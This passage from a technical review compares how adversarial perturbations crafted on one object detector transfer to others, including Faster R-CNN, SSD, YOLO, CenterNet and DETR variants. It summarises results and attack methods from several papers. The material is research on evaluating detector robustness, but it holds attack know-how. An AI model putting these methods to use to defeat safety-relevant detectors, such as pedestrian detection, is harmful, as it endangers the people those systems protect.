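Chow and colleagues conclude that a shared backbone does not guarantee transfer, because perturbations made on Faster R-CNN transfer poorly to the SSDs even though all of these detectors use VGG16. But their input sizes also differ. In a resizing test, Faster R-CNN's own perturbations reduced its mAP by only 23% at 300 pixels, compared with 78% at 500 pixels. Shrinking could therefore explain much of the failure on SSD300, but it cannot fully explain the failure on SSD512, which works at close to 500 pixels and lost only 2% of its mAP.

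The attacks are harder to compare because their perturbations differ in size. On Faster R-CNN, RAP's average $L_2$ distance was about a sixth of TOG's, and DAG's was about a thirtieth of TOG's, so RAP and DAG may have transferred weakly partly because they changed the images so little. UEA did the most damage of the four attacks to every other detector. If it worked by corrupting features specific to VGG16, the SSDs should have lost the most. They lost 38% and 40%, while YOLOv3-D lost 38% and YOLOv3-M lost 56%. These results fit better with Chow and colleagues' explanation that UEA distorts images heavily.

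The same perturbation can also cause different errors in different detectors. In one photograph of a cyclist, a TOG attack made SSD300 label the person and the bicycle as buses, while SSD512 reported objects that were not there. The mAP over 4,952 images does not show how often this happens, because both kinds of error lower it.

### When Faster R-CNN is a good source

Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Generic and Controllable Attacks Against Object Detection*, found strong transfer from Faster R-CNN. Their attack, LGP, uses only the boxes and scores that a detector outputs before NMS, so it does not depend on an RPN or on anchors. For each true object, it selects ten predictions, five by overlap with the true box and five by score, and tracks the closest matches as the image changes. It then pushes the predicted boxes away from the object and to the wrong size, and raises their "background"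 scores. LGP keeps the perturbation small with a penalty on visible change rather than a fixed pixel limit. The penalty also concentrates the perturbation on objects that the detector still finds.

The first of two transfer tests used Faster R-CNN as the only source. Li and colleagues compared LGP with five other attacks, adjusted to give similar image quality. Two are versions of PGD, one aimed at class scores and one at box positions. CWA weights the loss by class. ATSS and GFL are one-stage detectors, FCOS is anchor-free and DetectoRS has two stages. The table gives mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and R101 and X101 stand for ResNet-101 and ResNeXt-101.

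| Attack on Faster R-CNN | ATSS (R101) | FCOS (X101) | GFL (X101) | DetectoRS (R101) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 54.0 | 54.0 | 59.0 | 61.0 |
| CWA | 28.2 | 19.6 | 44.1 | 45.6 |
| PGD on classes | 29.5 | 32.2 | 43.7 | 44.4 |
| TOG | 20.0 | 27.5 | 42.7 | 41.4 |
| PGD on boxes | 17.8 | 22.6 | 43.1 | 41.7 |
| DAG | 11.8 | 10.6 | 32.7 | 27.6 |
| LGP | 10.1 | 10.9 | 34.2 | 30.5 |
| LGP, three backbones combined | 3.8 | 8.8 | 15.6 | 17.5 |

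DetectoRS is the only target from the source's own family, but under every attack it lost a smaller share of its mAP than ATSS and FCOS. Under LGP, for example, it lost 50%, compared with 81% for ATSS and 80% for FCOS. DetectoRS has a modified backbone and feature pyramid, so it may not closely resemble the source in other respects.

For the last row, Li and colleagues combined perturbations from three Faster R-CNNs with ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNeXt-101 backbones. This roughly halved the mAP of GFL and DetectoRS compared with plain LGP. All three sources had the same detection head, and each target shares its backbone type with one of them. Combining three perturbations may also have changed the images more, so the larger drop may not be due to the matching backbones.

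In the second test, each detector served as both source and target, and all had a ResNet-50 backbone. The first group, tested on COCO, consists of Faster R-CNN (two-stage), TOOD (one-stage) and Deformable DETR (a variant of DETR that trains faster). The second group predicts rotated boxes in aerial photographs from the DOTA dataset: Oriented R-CNN (two-stage), S²A-Net (one-stage) and AO2-DETR (DETR-style).

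| Dataset and source | Two-stage target | One-stage target | DETR-style target |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, no attack | 51.0 | 51.8 | 60.7 |
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | **1.5** | 13.7 | 25.8 |
| COCO, TOOD | 17.8 | **5.9** | 24.1 |
| COCO, Deformable DETR | 38.6 or 39.4 | 38.6 or 39.4 | **12.3** |
| DOTA, no attack | 83.3 | 81.2 | 85.0 |
| DOTA, Oriented R-CNN | **4.0** | 24.7 | 32.3 |
| DOTA, S²A-Net | 38.7 | **5.2** | 37.0 |
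| DOTA, AO2-DETR | 51.5 | 49.5 | **8.5** |

In the Deformable DETR row, the paper lists 12.3 under Faster R-CNN, but elsewhere it gives 12.3 as Deformable DETR's score under its own attack. The row's values are probably out of order, so the other two could belong to either target. Both values represent a loss of about a quarter.

Perturbations made on Faster R-CNN reduced TOOD's mAP by 74%, and those made on TOOD reduced Faster R-CNN's by 65%. These losses are far larger than any that Faster R-CNN perturbations caused in another detector in Chow and colleagues' TOG tests. Adding the TOOD perturbation to the Faster R-CNN one reduced Deformable DETR to 8.9 mAP, although neither alone reduced it below 24. The DOTA results can't confirm that combining perturbations strengthens the attack, because the rows for combined perturbations only repeat numbers from elsewhere in the table.

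Li and colleagues conclude that convolutional and transformer-based sources behave very differently, and the DETR-style sources were indeed the weakest in both groups. They also conclude that two-stage sources transfer better, which they attribute to higher-quality proposals, but the evidence that they transfer better is thin. The fairest comparison is on a third detector that neither source resembles, and those results are split. The two-stage Oriented R-CNN beat the one-stage S²A-Net against AO2-DETR, but the one-stage TOOD slightly beat the two-stage Faster R-CNN against Deformable DETR.

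Their third conclusion is that more visible perturbations transfer better, with transfer nearly proportional to FID, a measure of how much the perturbed images as a set differ from the originals. This does not hold on DOTA, where AO2-DETR's perturbations had the highest FID of the three sources but transferred worst.

### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies used TOG to craft perturbations on Faster R-CNN and tested them on other detectors. Those detectors lost between 0.4% and 5% of their mAP in Chow and colleagues' tests and between 28% and 63% in Li and colleagues'. Several differences between the studies could contribute to this gap.

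Both studies used an attack called TOG, but with different losses. Chow and colleagues raised all of Faster R-CNN's losses, while Li and colleagues used the version that makes objects vanish. A perturbation that hides objects might transfer better than one that causes errors of any kind, but neither study compared the two versions across detectors.

Image size probably also matters. In the 2020 study, every perturbation from Faster R-CNN had to still work after being shrunk. Li and colleagues took their COCO detectors from the MMDetection library, which normally gives such detectors images of the same size.

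The backbones differ too. Li and colleagues' targets have ResNet or ResNeXt backbones, which are closely related to those in their Faster R-CNNs. Chow and colleagues' YOLOv3 models have backbones unrelated to VGG16, which could explain the weak transfer to them but not to the SSDs.

Finally, the studies share few target detectors. Li and colleagues included no SSD or YOLO models in these transfer tests, and Chow and colleagues included nothing newer than YOLOv3. SSD512's resistance to perturbations from Faster R-CNN may therefore be specific to those two networks.

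### Six detectors with matched backbones

A more recent experiment by Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, removes several of these differences. They were developing a defence that compares the outputs of two models, so they needed to know which models fail together. They ran 40 steps of PGD with a limit of 16 levels on 1,000 driving images from the BDD100k dataset. Their sources and targets included three Faster R-CNNs and three RetinaNets, with one model in each family using ResNet-50, one ResNet-101 and one a transformer backbone (Swin-T for Faster R-CNN, PVT for RetinaNet). Clean mAP was similar throughout, from 28.7 to 31.8.

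The table converts their results to relative mAP drops in percent, with F for Faster R-CNN and R for RetinaNet.

| Source | F, R50 | F, R101 | F, Swin-T | R, R50 | R, R101 | R, PVT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, R50 | **99** | 75 | 47 | 92 | 74 | 57 |
| F, R101 | 81 | **99** | 48 | 85 | 92 | 56 |
| F, Swin-T | 39 | 39 | **95** | 41 | 39 | 38 |
| R, R50 | 99 | 89 | 64 | **100** | 91 | 75 |
| R, R101 | 88 | 97 | 62 | 91 | **100** | 70 |
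| R, PVT | 61 | 57 | 53 | 64 | 59 | **100** |

When the source and target had the same ResNet but belonged to different families, the target lost 92% to 99% of its mAP. Within a family, it lost 75% to 91% when the two had ResNets of different depths, and 39% to 75% when one had a ResNet and the other a transformer backbone. Chen and colleagues conclude that the backbone affects transfer more than the rest of the architecture does.

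The perturbation budget here is twice that of TOG, and losses near 100% make any difference between heads hard to detect. A shared backbone and a nearly identical design also did not ensure the best transfer. Mask R-CNN is a Faster R-CNN with an added branch that outlines each object. Perturbations made on a Mask R-CNN with ResNet-50 caused a loss of only 71% on the Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50, compared with 99% for those made on a RetinaNet with the same backbone. Mask R-CNN's training for segmentation may have made its features less similar to Faster R-CNN's.

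### YOLOv8 and larger sources

*Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (Pham, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) tested five sizes of YOLOv8, from nano to extra large, alongside Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and a detector listed only as "Swin-T". YOLOv8 no longer uses anchors, so this comparison extends beyond the anchor-based designs above.

The attack follows the gradient of the full detection loss, using its size as well as its sign, and changes pixels only inside the boxes that the source detector currently predicts. It stops when the source detector finds no more objects, or earlier if it reaches a chosen distortion level or success rate. On COCO, with a confidence threshold of 0.5, clean mAP ranged from 22.9 for RetinaNet to 40.0 for YOLOv8x. The table gives the relative mAP drop in percent.

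| Source | v8n | v8s | v8m | v8l | v8x | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v8n | **100** | 46 | 32 | 27 | 26 | 51 | 53 | 47 |
| v8s | 87 | **100** | 55 | 47 | 44 | 65 | 68 | 58 |
| v8m | 91 | 87 | **100** | 66 | 62 | 75 | 78 | 67 |
| v8l | 93 | 89 | 81 | **100** | 72 | 77 | 81 | 69 |
| v8x | 94 | 91 | 85 | 83 | **100** | 81 | 84 | 74 |
| Faster R-CNN | 85 | 79 | 72 | 66 | 65 | **100** | 97 | 61 |
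| RetinaNet | 76 | 70 | 62 | 56 | 55 | 92 | **99** | 51 |
| Swin-T | 88 | 82 | 74 | 68 | 64 | 59 | 62 | **100** |

Perturbations made on larger YOLOv8 models transferred better to every other detector. Those made on YOLOv8n reduced YOLOv8x's mAP by 26%, while those made on YOLOv8x reduced YOLOv8n's by 94%. Pham and colleagues suggest that perturbations from complex models disturb features common to many backbones.

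However, their attack also changed images much more when the source model was large. They measured distortion as one minus the correlation between the original and perturbed images. For an example photograph of a bear, distortion was 0.0004 with YOLOv8n and 0.056 with YOLOv8x, about 140 times as much. Perturbations from larger models might still transfer better at equal distortion, but this experiment can't separate the effect of model size from that of distortion.

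The same problem affects Pham and colleagues' results on PASCAL VOC, where perturbations made on any YOLOv8 model left every detector with less than 1.3 mAP. Even perturbations from YOLOv8n, the weakest source on COCO, reduced YOLOv8x from 64.00 to 1.25. They present this as evidence that the attack works across datasets, but such a uniform drop could equally mean that the perturbations were much stronger on those images.

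In the COCO table, perturbations made on Faster R-CNN reduced YOLOv8x's mAP by 65%, more than those made on the nano, small or medium YOLOv8. Only those made on YOLOv8l reduced it more, by 72%.

*NumbOD* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, AAAI 2025) attacked nine detectors, including Faster R-CNN, YOLOv5 and Deformable DETR, with full access to each, so it did not measure transfer. With a budget of 8 levels, every detector lost at least 89% of its mAP on COCO, so none of these designs protects a detector from an attacker who has its weights. For patches, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports figures for some newer YOLO versions, up to YOLOv9, and *AdvSerial* (2026) reports stronger transfer within the YOLO family than from YOLO to Faster R-CNN.

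### The two directions of one pair

In each of the four experiments that measured transfer, perturbations transferred better between at least one pair of detectors from different families than between a pair from the same family. Family membership alone is therefore a poor predictor of how much damage a perturbation will do.

Direction matters, but not in a consistent way. The table sets out the relative mAP drop for pairs that include Faster R-CNN.

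| Other detector | Study | From Faster R-CNN | To Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD300 | Chow and colleagues | 0.4% | 25% |
| SSD512 | Chow and colleagues | 2% | 47% |
| YOLOv3-D | Chow and colleagues | 5% | 18% |
| TOOD | Li and colleagues | 74% | 65% |
| RetinaNet, both with ResNet-50 | Chen and colleagues | 92% | 99% |
| RetinaNet | Pham and colleagues | 97% | 92% |
| YOLOv8n | Pham and colleagues | 85% | 51% |
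| YOLOv8x | Pham and colleagues | 65% | 81% |

Between Faster R-CNN and YOLOv8, the stronger direction of transfer depends on the size of the YOLO model. Perturbations made on Faster R-CNN do more damage to YOLOv8n than perturbations made on YOLOv8n do to Faster R-CNN, but the reverse is true for YOLOv8x. If the two-stage design itself made perturbations transfer poorly, the first column of percentages should be lower in every row, and it isn't for YOLOv8n.

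The ranking of sources also changes between studies. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, perturbations made on RetinaNet with ResNet-50 transferred better to all four other detectors in the table than those made on the matching Faster R-CNN. Pham and colleagues found the reverse on COCO, where Faster R-CNN was the better source against all six other detectors. Chen and colleagues used PGD with the same pixel limit for both sources, whereas Pham and colleagues' attack could keep changing an image until the source stopped finding objects. If Faster R-CNN needed more distortion to reach that point, its perturbations would be stronger when tested on other detectors. Repeating Pham and colleagues' experiment with equal distortion for every source would test this.

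## Do anchor-free detectors resist perturbations made on anchor-based ones?

In the measurements, anchor-free detectors do not consistently resist perturbations made on anchor-based ones. One reason to expect resistance comes from tests of DAG, which attacks Faster R-CNN's region proposals. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Local Attack*, found that DAG perturbations barely affected the anchor-free CenterNet, and concluded that they do not work on anchor-free detectors. But the same perturbations also failed on SSD300, which has anchors. JPEG compression had already removed most of their effect on Faster R-CNN, so they were a poor test of any other detector's resistance.

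### What CenterNet exposes to an attacker

By default, CenterNet reports the peaks in its class heatmaps that score above 0.3. An attacker with access to the network can compute the gradient of any heatmap score with respect to the pixels. CenterNet has no region proposals, so DAG cannot run on it without changes.

In *Transferable Adversarial Examples for Anchor Free Object Detection*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2021) first tried changing the predicted class at every position where CenterNet had detected an object. This barely lowered mAP. When they attacked the centre of a person, a neighbouring position sometimes produced almost the same box instead. In other cases, new peaks appeared in the upper and lower halves of the body, both still labelled as a person.

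They therefore also attacked "runner-up" positions, whose scores are just below the detection threshold, by targeting every position that scored above 0.1. The resulting category-wise attacks target all objects of a class together, whereas DAG, as Liao and colleagues describe it, attacks one proposal at a time. They expected category-wise attacks to transfer better because the perturbation is less closely fitted to a single object.

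The dense category-wise attack (DCA) is a form of PGD. For each class $C_j$ in the image, it adds up the classification loss over the set $S_j$ of target positions and scales the gradient so that its largest entry is 1:

$$g_j = \frac{\nabla_x \sum_{s \in S_j} \text{CE}(f(x,s), C_j)}{\big\|\nabla_x \sum_{s \in S_j} \text{CE}(f(x,s), C_j)\big\|_\infty}, \qquad x \leftarrow x + \frac{\epsilon}{M}\,\text{sign}\Big(\sum_j g_j\Big)$$

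CE is the cross-entropy loss and $M$ is the maximum number of steps. The scaling stops a class with many objects from dominating the update. After each step, DCA drops the positions that no longer predict the original class with a score above 0.1.

The sparse category-wise attack (SCA) is designed to change as few pixels as possible. It starts with the class that has the highest total score and finds a dense perturbation that changes the prediction at that class's target positions. Near this perturbed image, it approximates the boundary between the two predictions as a flat surface. It then returns to the original image and changes one pixel value at a time, beginning with the most influential, until it reaches that surface. The process repeats until no target positions remain. SCA took 20 to 92 seconds per PASCAL VOC image, while DCA took less than a second.

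### Transfer from CenterNet

Liao and colleagues ran both attacks on CenterNet with two backbones, ResNet-18 and DLA34. They saved the perturbed images as JPEG files before testing them, as an attacker sharing images online might have to. The table gives mAP in percent on PASCAL VOC, with results on the source detector in bold.

| Attack and source | CenterNet, ResNet-18 | CenterNet, DLA34 | CenterNet, ResNet-101 | Faster R-CNN | SSD300 |
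|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 67 | 77 | 76 | 71 | 77 |
| DAG, Faster R-CNN | 65 | 75 | 74 | **60** | 76 |
| DCA, ResNet-18 | **10** | 62 | 65 | 61 | 72 |
| DCA, DLA34 | 50 | **7** | 62 | 53 | 67 |
| SCA, ResNet-18 | **31** | 62 | 61 | 55 | 70 |
| SCA, DLA34 | 42 | **41** | 53 | 44 | 62 |

Faster R-CNN was about as vulnerable to these perturbations as another CenterNet. DCA perturbations made on the DLA34 CenterNet reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP by 25%, compared with 25% and 18% for the two other CenterNets. SCA perturbations reduced it by 38%, compared with 37% and 30%. Faster R-CNN had a VGG16 backbone, so a shared backbone can't explain its vulnerability.

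SSD300 lost about half as much as Faster R-CNN in each of these tests. Its small input size may partly explain this. According to the group's later description of the experiments, the attacks used 512-pixel images, which SSD300 shrinks to 300 pixels. Chow and colleagues had found that shrinking weakens perturbations much more than enlarging does.

On COCO, Liao and colleagues replaced the two anchor-based targets with CornerNet, an anchor-free detector that finds the corners of a box instead of its centre.

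| Attack and source | CenterNet, ResNet-18 | CenterNet, DLA34 | CenterNet, ResNet-101 | CornerNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 29 | 37 | 37 | 43 |
| DCA, ResNet-18 | **1** | 29 | 28 | 38 |
| DCA, DLA34 | 10 | **1** | 12 | 13 |
| SCA, ResNet-18 | **11** | 27 | 24 | 35 |
| SCA, DLA34 | 7 | **6** | 9 | 12 |

DCA perturbations made on CenterNet reduced CornerNet's mAP by 12% when CenterNet had a ResNet-18 backbone and by 70% when it had a DLA34 backbone.

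In the earlier preprint *Category-wise Attack*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2020) suggested that more accurate detectors produce better perturbations because their heatmaps are more precise. They checked this by comparing heatmaps for one randomly chosen image, in which DLA34's scores were more concentrated on the dogs. They attributed the stronger transfer on COCO to the targets' lower clean accuracy and confidence. That would explain only part of the increase, which also depended on the source detector. The loss that DCA caused in the ResNet-101 CenterNet rose from 18% on VOC to 68% on COCO with DLA34 as the source, but only from 14% to 24% with ResNet-18.

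### What JPEG compression removes

JPEG compression discards fine detail, which can include much of a perturbation. Its effect is clearest when the source and target are the same detector, as in these VOC results:

| Attack and source | Clean mAP | Attacked, before JPEG | Attacked, after JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAG, Faster R-CNN | 70–71 | 5 | 60 |
| DCA, ResNet-18 | 67 | 7 | 10 |
| DCA, DLA34 | 77 | 5 | 7 |
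| SCA, ResNet-18 | 67 | 6 | 31 |
| SCA, DLA34 | 77 | 11 | 41 |

DCA lost almost none of its effect, while DAG, which had nearly disabled Faster R-CNN, now reduced its mAP by about 15%. SCA lost much of its effect on its source detector but still did more damage than DCA to almost every other detector. An attack's performance on its source detector is therefore a poor predictor of how well it transfers compared with other attacks.

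JPEG compression also distorts the group's transfer score, which divides the target's relative mAP drop by the source's. (The transfer rate used by Nazeri and colleagues divides absolute losses.) For SCA from DLA34 to Faster R-CNN, the score is 0.82 in the 2021 paper, which uses the source's mAP after compression, and 0.44 in the group's 2023 paper, which uses the source's mAP before compression, even though Faster R-CNN's mAP under attack is 44 in both.

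### What the 2023 follow-up adds

*Attacking Important Pixels for Anchor-free Detectors* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduced two versions of DCA that change fewer pixels than the original, which it renamed DCA-G, for "global". DCA-L keeps only the part of the perturbation inside squares around the target positions. DCA-S uses gradients from several network layers to find the regions that matter most to the predictions, and perturbs only those.

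The table gives mAP on VOC for the attacks from the DLA34 CenterNet, with DAG for comparison. Average change is the root mean square of the pixel changes, in thousandths of the full pixel range.

| Attack | Pixels changed | Average change | CenterNet, ResNet-18 | CenterNet, ResNet-101 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | – | 71 | 79 | 71 | 74 |
| DAG, Faster R-CNN | 99% | 3.2 | 65 | 72 | **5** | 72 |
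| DCA-G | 99% | 5.1 | 50 | 62 | 53 | 67 |
| DCA-L | 32% | 2.8 | 48 | 60 | 51 | 66 |
| DCA-S | 28% | 2.2 | 52 | 62 | 57 | 70 |
| SCA | 0.3% | 0.44 | 42 | 53 | 44 | 62 |

DCA-L transferred slightly better than DCA-G while changing the images little more than half as much on average, so perturbing the background didn't improve transfer. DCA-L also changed the images slightly less than DAG did but did far more damage to the CenterNets and SSD, so perturbation size doesn't explain DAG's poor transfer in these tests. SCA's figures look even more impressive, but the pixel counts need checking because the example images in the 2020 preprint have between 2% and 12% of their pixels changed, far above the averages of less than 1% that it reports.

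Most of the DCA-G and SCA transfer results repeat the 2021 values, although the clean scores of three targets have changed. For example, SSD's clean mAP fell from 77 to 74, so its mAP loss under DCA drops from 13% to 9%. *Fast Local Attack* also doesn't independently confirm the results, because its VOC transfer results match the DCA-L row at one image size and the DCA-G row at another.

Xie and colleagues also tested DAG on COCO, where it reduced the three CenterNets' mAP by 11% to 17% and CornerNet's by 7%. Its transfer was weak there too, though stronger than on VOC. They list poor transfer to SSD as a limitation of their own attacks, and suggest that SSD relies less on the positions that CenterNet's heatmap highlights. They did not test whether the difference in input size explains the poor transfer instead.

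### Is the target resistant, or is the source weak?

In the 2021 experiment, DAG perturbations reduced the three CenterNets' mAP by about 3% each and that of SSD300, which uses anchors, by 1%. If the lack of anchors protected CenterNet, SSD300 should have lost more. Chow and colleagues' tests also count against that explanation, since DAG reduced the mAP of two SSDs and two YOLOv3 models, all anchor-based, by between 1% and 3%.

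DAG was stronger in Li and colleagues' comparison, where it reduced the mAP of the anchor-free FCOS by 80% and that of the two-stage DetectoRS by 55%. Matching the attacks for image quality may have made DAG's perturbations larger there than in the other studies.

A fairer test would run one attack in both directions. *Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack* (2022) does this with an attack that needs only a detector's boxes and scores, so it works on detectors with or without anchors. The attack adds square blocks of noise around objects, reversing the sign of the noise in half of each block, and keeps the changes that do more damage. It queries the source detector up to 4,000 times per image. The paper then tests the finished perturbations on the other detectors without further queries. The table shows the results, converted to relative mAP drops in percent. They come from only 100 COCO images.

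| Source | Faster R-CNN | ATSS | YOLOv3 | FCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | **59** | 44 | 51 | 50 |
| ATSS | 49 | **63** | 47 | 48 |
| YOLOv3 | 37 | 33 | **47** | 35 |
| FCOS | 45 | 35 | 64 | **57** |

FCOS was no harder to mislead than the anchor-based detectors. Perturbations made on Faster R-CNN reduced FCOS's mAP by 50%, almost the same as YOLOv3's. Perturbations made on ATSS reduced the mAP of FCOS and Faster R-CNN by nearly equal proportions. FCOS and Faster R-CNN both have ResNet-50 backbones here, which may help perturbations transfer between them, but perturbations made on YOLOv3, which has a Darknet-53 backbone, also reduced their mAP by nearly equal proportions.

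In the same experiment, transfer depended heavily on the attack. Three gradient-based attacks on Faster R-CNN left it with 5 mAP or less, but their perturbations reduced FCOS's accuracy by only 6%, 11% and 22%. YOLOv3 lost less, between 4% and 11%. The rectangle attack's perturbations, also made on Faster R-CNN, halved FCOS's accuracy, so a test using only the weakest gradient-based attack might have made FCOS look resistant.

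Anchor-free detectors show no advantage either when the attacker can query the target a few times. In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), an attack using two source detectors and about eight queries per image succeeded on 86% of images against the anchor-free RepPoints and 81% against the anchor-based RetinaNet. Before it used the target's feedback, the attack succeeded on only 27% of images against RetinaNet.

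### Newer attacks and anchor-free YOLO models

Some attacks that transfer well between image classifiers fail on detectors for a reason unrelated to the target's design. They average gradients over randomly altered copies of an image, for example with blocks shuffled or the picture rotated, but leave the true boxes where they were. *A Unified Spatial Alignment Framework for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks* (Liang and Pun, 2026) points out that a detector's boxes have to move with the pixels. If shuffling moves a car to the left of the image while its box stays on the right, the gradient is computed using the wrong location for the car.

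They tested this correction on 5,000 COCO images with nine detectors, including FCOS, YOLOv8, YOLOv10 and YOLOv12. Moving the boxes lowered average mAP under attack from 17.89 to 5.25. The average mixes anchor-based and anchor-free detectors, so it doesn't rank the two groups. But the drop shows that a faulty attack can make detectors look robust.

In the COCO results of Pham and colleagues, perturbations made on Faster R-CNN did less damage to the anchor-free YOLOv8 models than to the anchor-based RetinaNet. This may be due to the backbone rather than the anchors, because RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN both have ResNet-50 backbones in this experiment. When the source was "Swin-T", which has a different backbone from all of these targets, every YOLOv8 model lost a larger share of its mAP than RetinaNet or Faster R-CNN did.

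## Do perturbations cross between convolutional and DETR-style detectors?

Whole-image perturbations transfer in both directions between convolutional and DETR-style detectors. Those made on DETRs can halve Faster R-CNN's accuracy, and some made on convolutional detectors leave DETR with a tenth of its accuracy or less. DINO with a large Swin backbone shows the clearest resistance, but this is not a general property of transformer-based detectors.

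### From DETR to Faster R-CNN

In a December 2024 preprint, followed by a journal version in 2026, Nazeri and colleagues made perturbations on each of four DETRs and tested them on the other three and on a Faster R-CNN. Two of the DETRs have a ResNet-50 backbone and two have a ResNet-101, and one of each pair is the finer-grid DC5 version. The Faster R-CNN has a ResNet-50 with a feature pyramid. The test images were the 5,000 in COCO's validation set and 1,871 from KITTI. For the KITTI tests, the researchers retrained all five detectors for 25 epochs.

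The table gives transfer rates (the target's AP loss as a percentage of the source's) for perturbations made on DETR-R50.

| Dataset and attack | DETR-R50-DC5 | DETR-R101 | DETR-R101-DC5 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, FGSM | 96.8 | 71.8 | 65.3 | 66.9 |
| COCO, PGD | 109.0 | 106.2 | 109.3 | 54.8 |
| COCO, Carlini-Wagner | 99.1 | 89.5 | 80.0 | 66.7 |
| KITTI, FGSM | 77.9 | 73.6 | 59.6 | 84.1 |
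| KITTI, PGD | 92.8 | 95.8 | 98.8 | 77.6 |
| KITTI, Carlini-Wagner | 88.7 | 88.1 | 87.5 | 72.2 |

The gap between Faster R-CNN and the DETRs other than the source is widest for PGD on COCO, where those DETRs lost slightly more AP than the source and Faster R-CNN lost about half as much. PGD transferred to Faster R-CNN at almost the same rate when two of the other DETRs were the source, at 51.6% from DETR-R50-DC5 and 51.0% from DETR-R101-DC5. With FGSM, Faster R-CNN lost almost as much AP as the two ResNet-101 DETRs. On KITTI, the order reverses for FGSM, with Faster R-CNN losing more points of AP than any of the other DETRs.

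Nazeri and colleagues write that transfer within the DETR family weakens as the target becomes more complex. This fits the results for FGSM and Carlini-Wagner but not PGD, which on KITTI transferred best to the most complex of the three targets.

### Is "limited" a fair description?

Nazeri and colleagues conclude that transfer from DETRs to Faster R-CNN is limited. This is hard to judge from their transfer rates on KITTI, because Faster R-CNN started with an AP of 0.553 and the DETRs with only 0.352 to 0.383. The next table converts the KITTI results to relative AP drops and gives the range over all four source DETRs.

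| Attack | Source DETR | Other DETRs | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 50–57% | 34–59% | 30–34% |
| PGD | 87–90% | 85–91% | 47–50% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 86–87% | 74–89% | 43–44% |

The FGSM reversal disappears when losses are measured as a share of each detector's clean AP. By that measure, Faster R-CNN lost less than any DETR in every combination of source and attack, though sometimes by only about a percentage point. The narrowing of the gap on KITTI therefore seems to come largely from Faster R-CNN's higher clean score.

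Transfer to Faster R-CNN is clearly weaker than transfer among these DETRs, but calling it "limited" is harder to defend. PGD perturbations computed without access to Faster R-CNN cut its AP on KITTI from 0.553 to between 0.28 and 0.29. On COCO, Faster R-CNN's clean score was not reported, but if it matched the 0.420 of Carion and colleagues' strengthened Faster R-CNN, PGD perturbations from DETR-R50 lowered it by 42%. TOG perturbations made on one of Chow and colleagues' YOLOv3 models lowered the other's score by only 11% or 16%.

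Nazeri and colleagues suggest combining different kinds of detector as a defence, so that an attack on a DETR does not mislead them all. On KITTI, however, PGD would still have halved the AP of the Faster R-CNN in such a combination.

The comparison within the family also favours transfer, because the four DETRs share an encoder, a decoder and a training recipe, and differ only in backbone depth and grid size. DINO is a more demanding test because it replaces DETR's global attention with deformable attention, in which each position attends to a few sampled points instead of the whole image. *Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer between DETR and DINO on COCO, using a ResNet-50 backbone for both, a budget of 8 levels and ten steps. The figures are AP (labelled mAP in the paper), with the relative drop in brackets.

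| Direction | Target's clean AP | Under AFOG | Under an attack on encoder attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR to DINO | 49.2 | 17.8 (64%) | 12.2 (75%) |
| DINO to DETR | 42.1 | 13.2 (69%) | 12.4 (71%) |

These losses are lower than the 85% to 91% that PGD caused among the four DETRs on KITTI, and higher than the 47% to 50% for Faster R-CNN. The attacks and datasets differ, so the ordering is only suggestive. Still, transfer seems to weaken gradually as the target becomes less similar to the source, rather than drop sharply outside the DETR family.

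Another weakness of the KITTI figures is that the DETRs may have been undertrained. DETR needs long training (500 epochs in Carion and colleagues' comparison), but these models were retrained for 25 epochs and had low clean scores. Undertrained DETRs might be easier to disrupt, which would exaggerate the contrast with Faster R-CNN.

### From convolutional detectors to DETR and DINO

Winter and colleagues measured transfer in the opposite direction in February 2026. They tested seven COCO-trained detectors on PASCAL VOC 2007 test images, using four attacks. CAA and EBAD try to make the detector mislabel objects, and OSFD distorts its features. PhantomSponges adds one fixed pattern to every image to flood the detector with false objects. The researchers trained this pattern on YOLOv3 with a separate set of VOC images.

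The table reproduces their results as relative mAP drops in percent. Bold marks a detector that served as a source for that attack.

| Target and backbone | Clean mAP | OSFD on YOLOv3 | OSFD on Faster R-CNN | OSFD on Mask R-CNN | EBAD, queried YOLOv3 | EBAD, queried Faster R-CNN | CAA, ε = 10 | CAA, ε = 30 | Phantom-Sponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, Darknet-53 | 75.8 | **91.3** | 70.4 | 67.3 | **74.5** | **69.3** | **83.8** | **92.1** | **16.0** |
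| FCOS, ResNet-50 | 78.9 | 92.6 | 96.7 | 88.7 | 39.0 | 36.0 | 17.7 | 41.2 | 18.8 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 79.3 | 90.7 | **95.7** | 89.8 | **72.5** | **67.1** | **89.0** | **95.7** | 17.2 |
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 80.3 | 89.5 | 93.4 | 89.8 | 53.9 | 47.4 | 23.9 | 54.7 | 18.4 |
| Mask R-CNN, Swin-T | 86.9 | 85.5 | 77.6 | **99.4** | 17.1 | 16.7 | 5.6 | 15.8 | 10.9 |
| YOLOX-l, CSPNet | 87.5 | 84.3 | 70.2 | 76.1 | 12.1 | 10.9 | 3.8 | 10.6 | 19.1 |
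| DINO, Swin-L | 89.6 | 27.3 | 15.4 | 40.2 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 2.3 |

CAA and EBAD each used both YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN as sources. The two EBAD columns differ only in which of these detectors the attack queried while refining the perturbation. No attack used FCOS, DETR, YOLOX or DINO as a source, so every figure in their rows is black-box. Mask R-CNN's row is also black-box, except for the OSFD perturbations made on Mask R-CNN itself.

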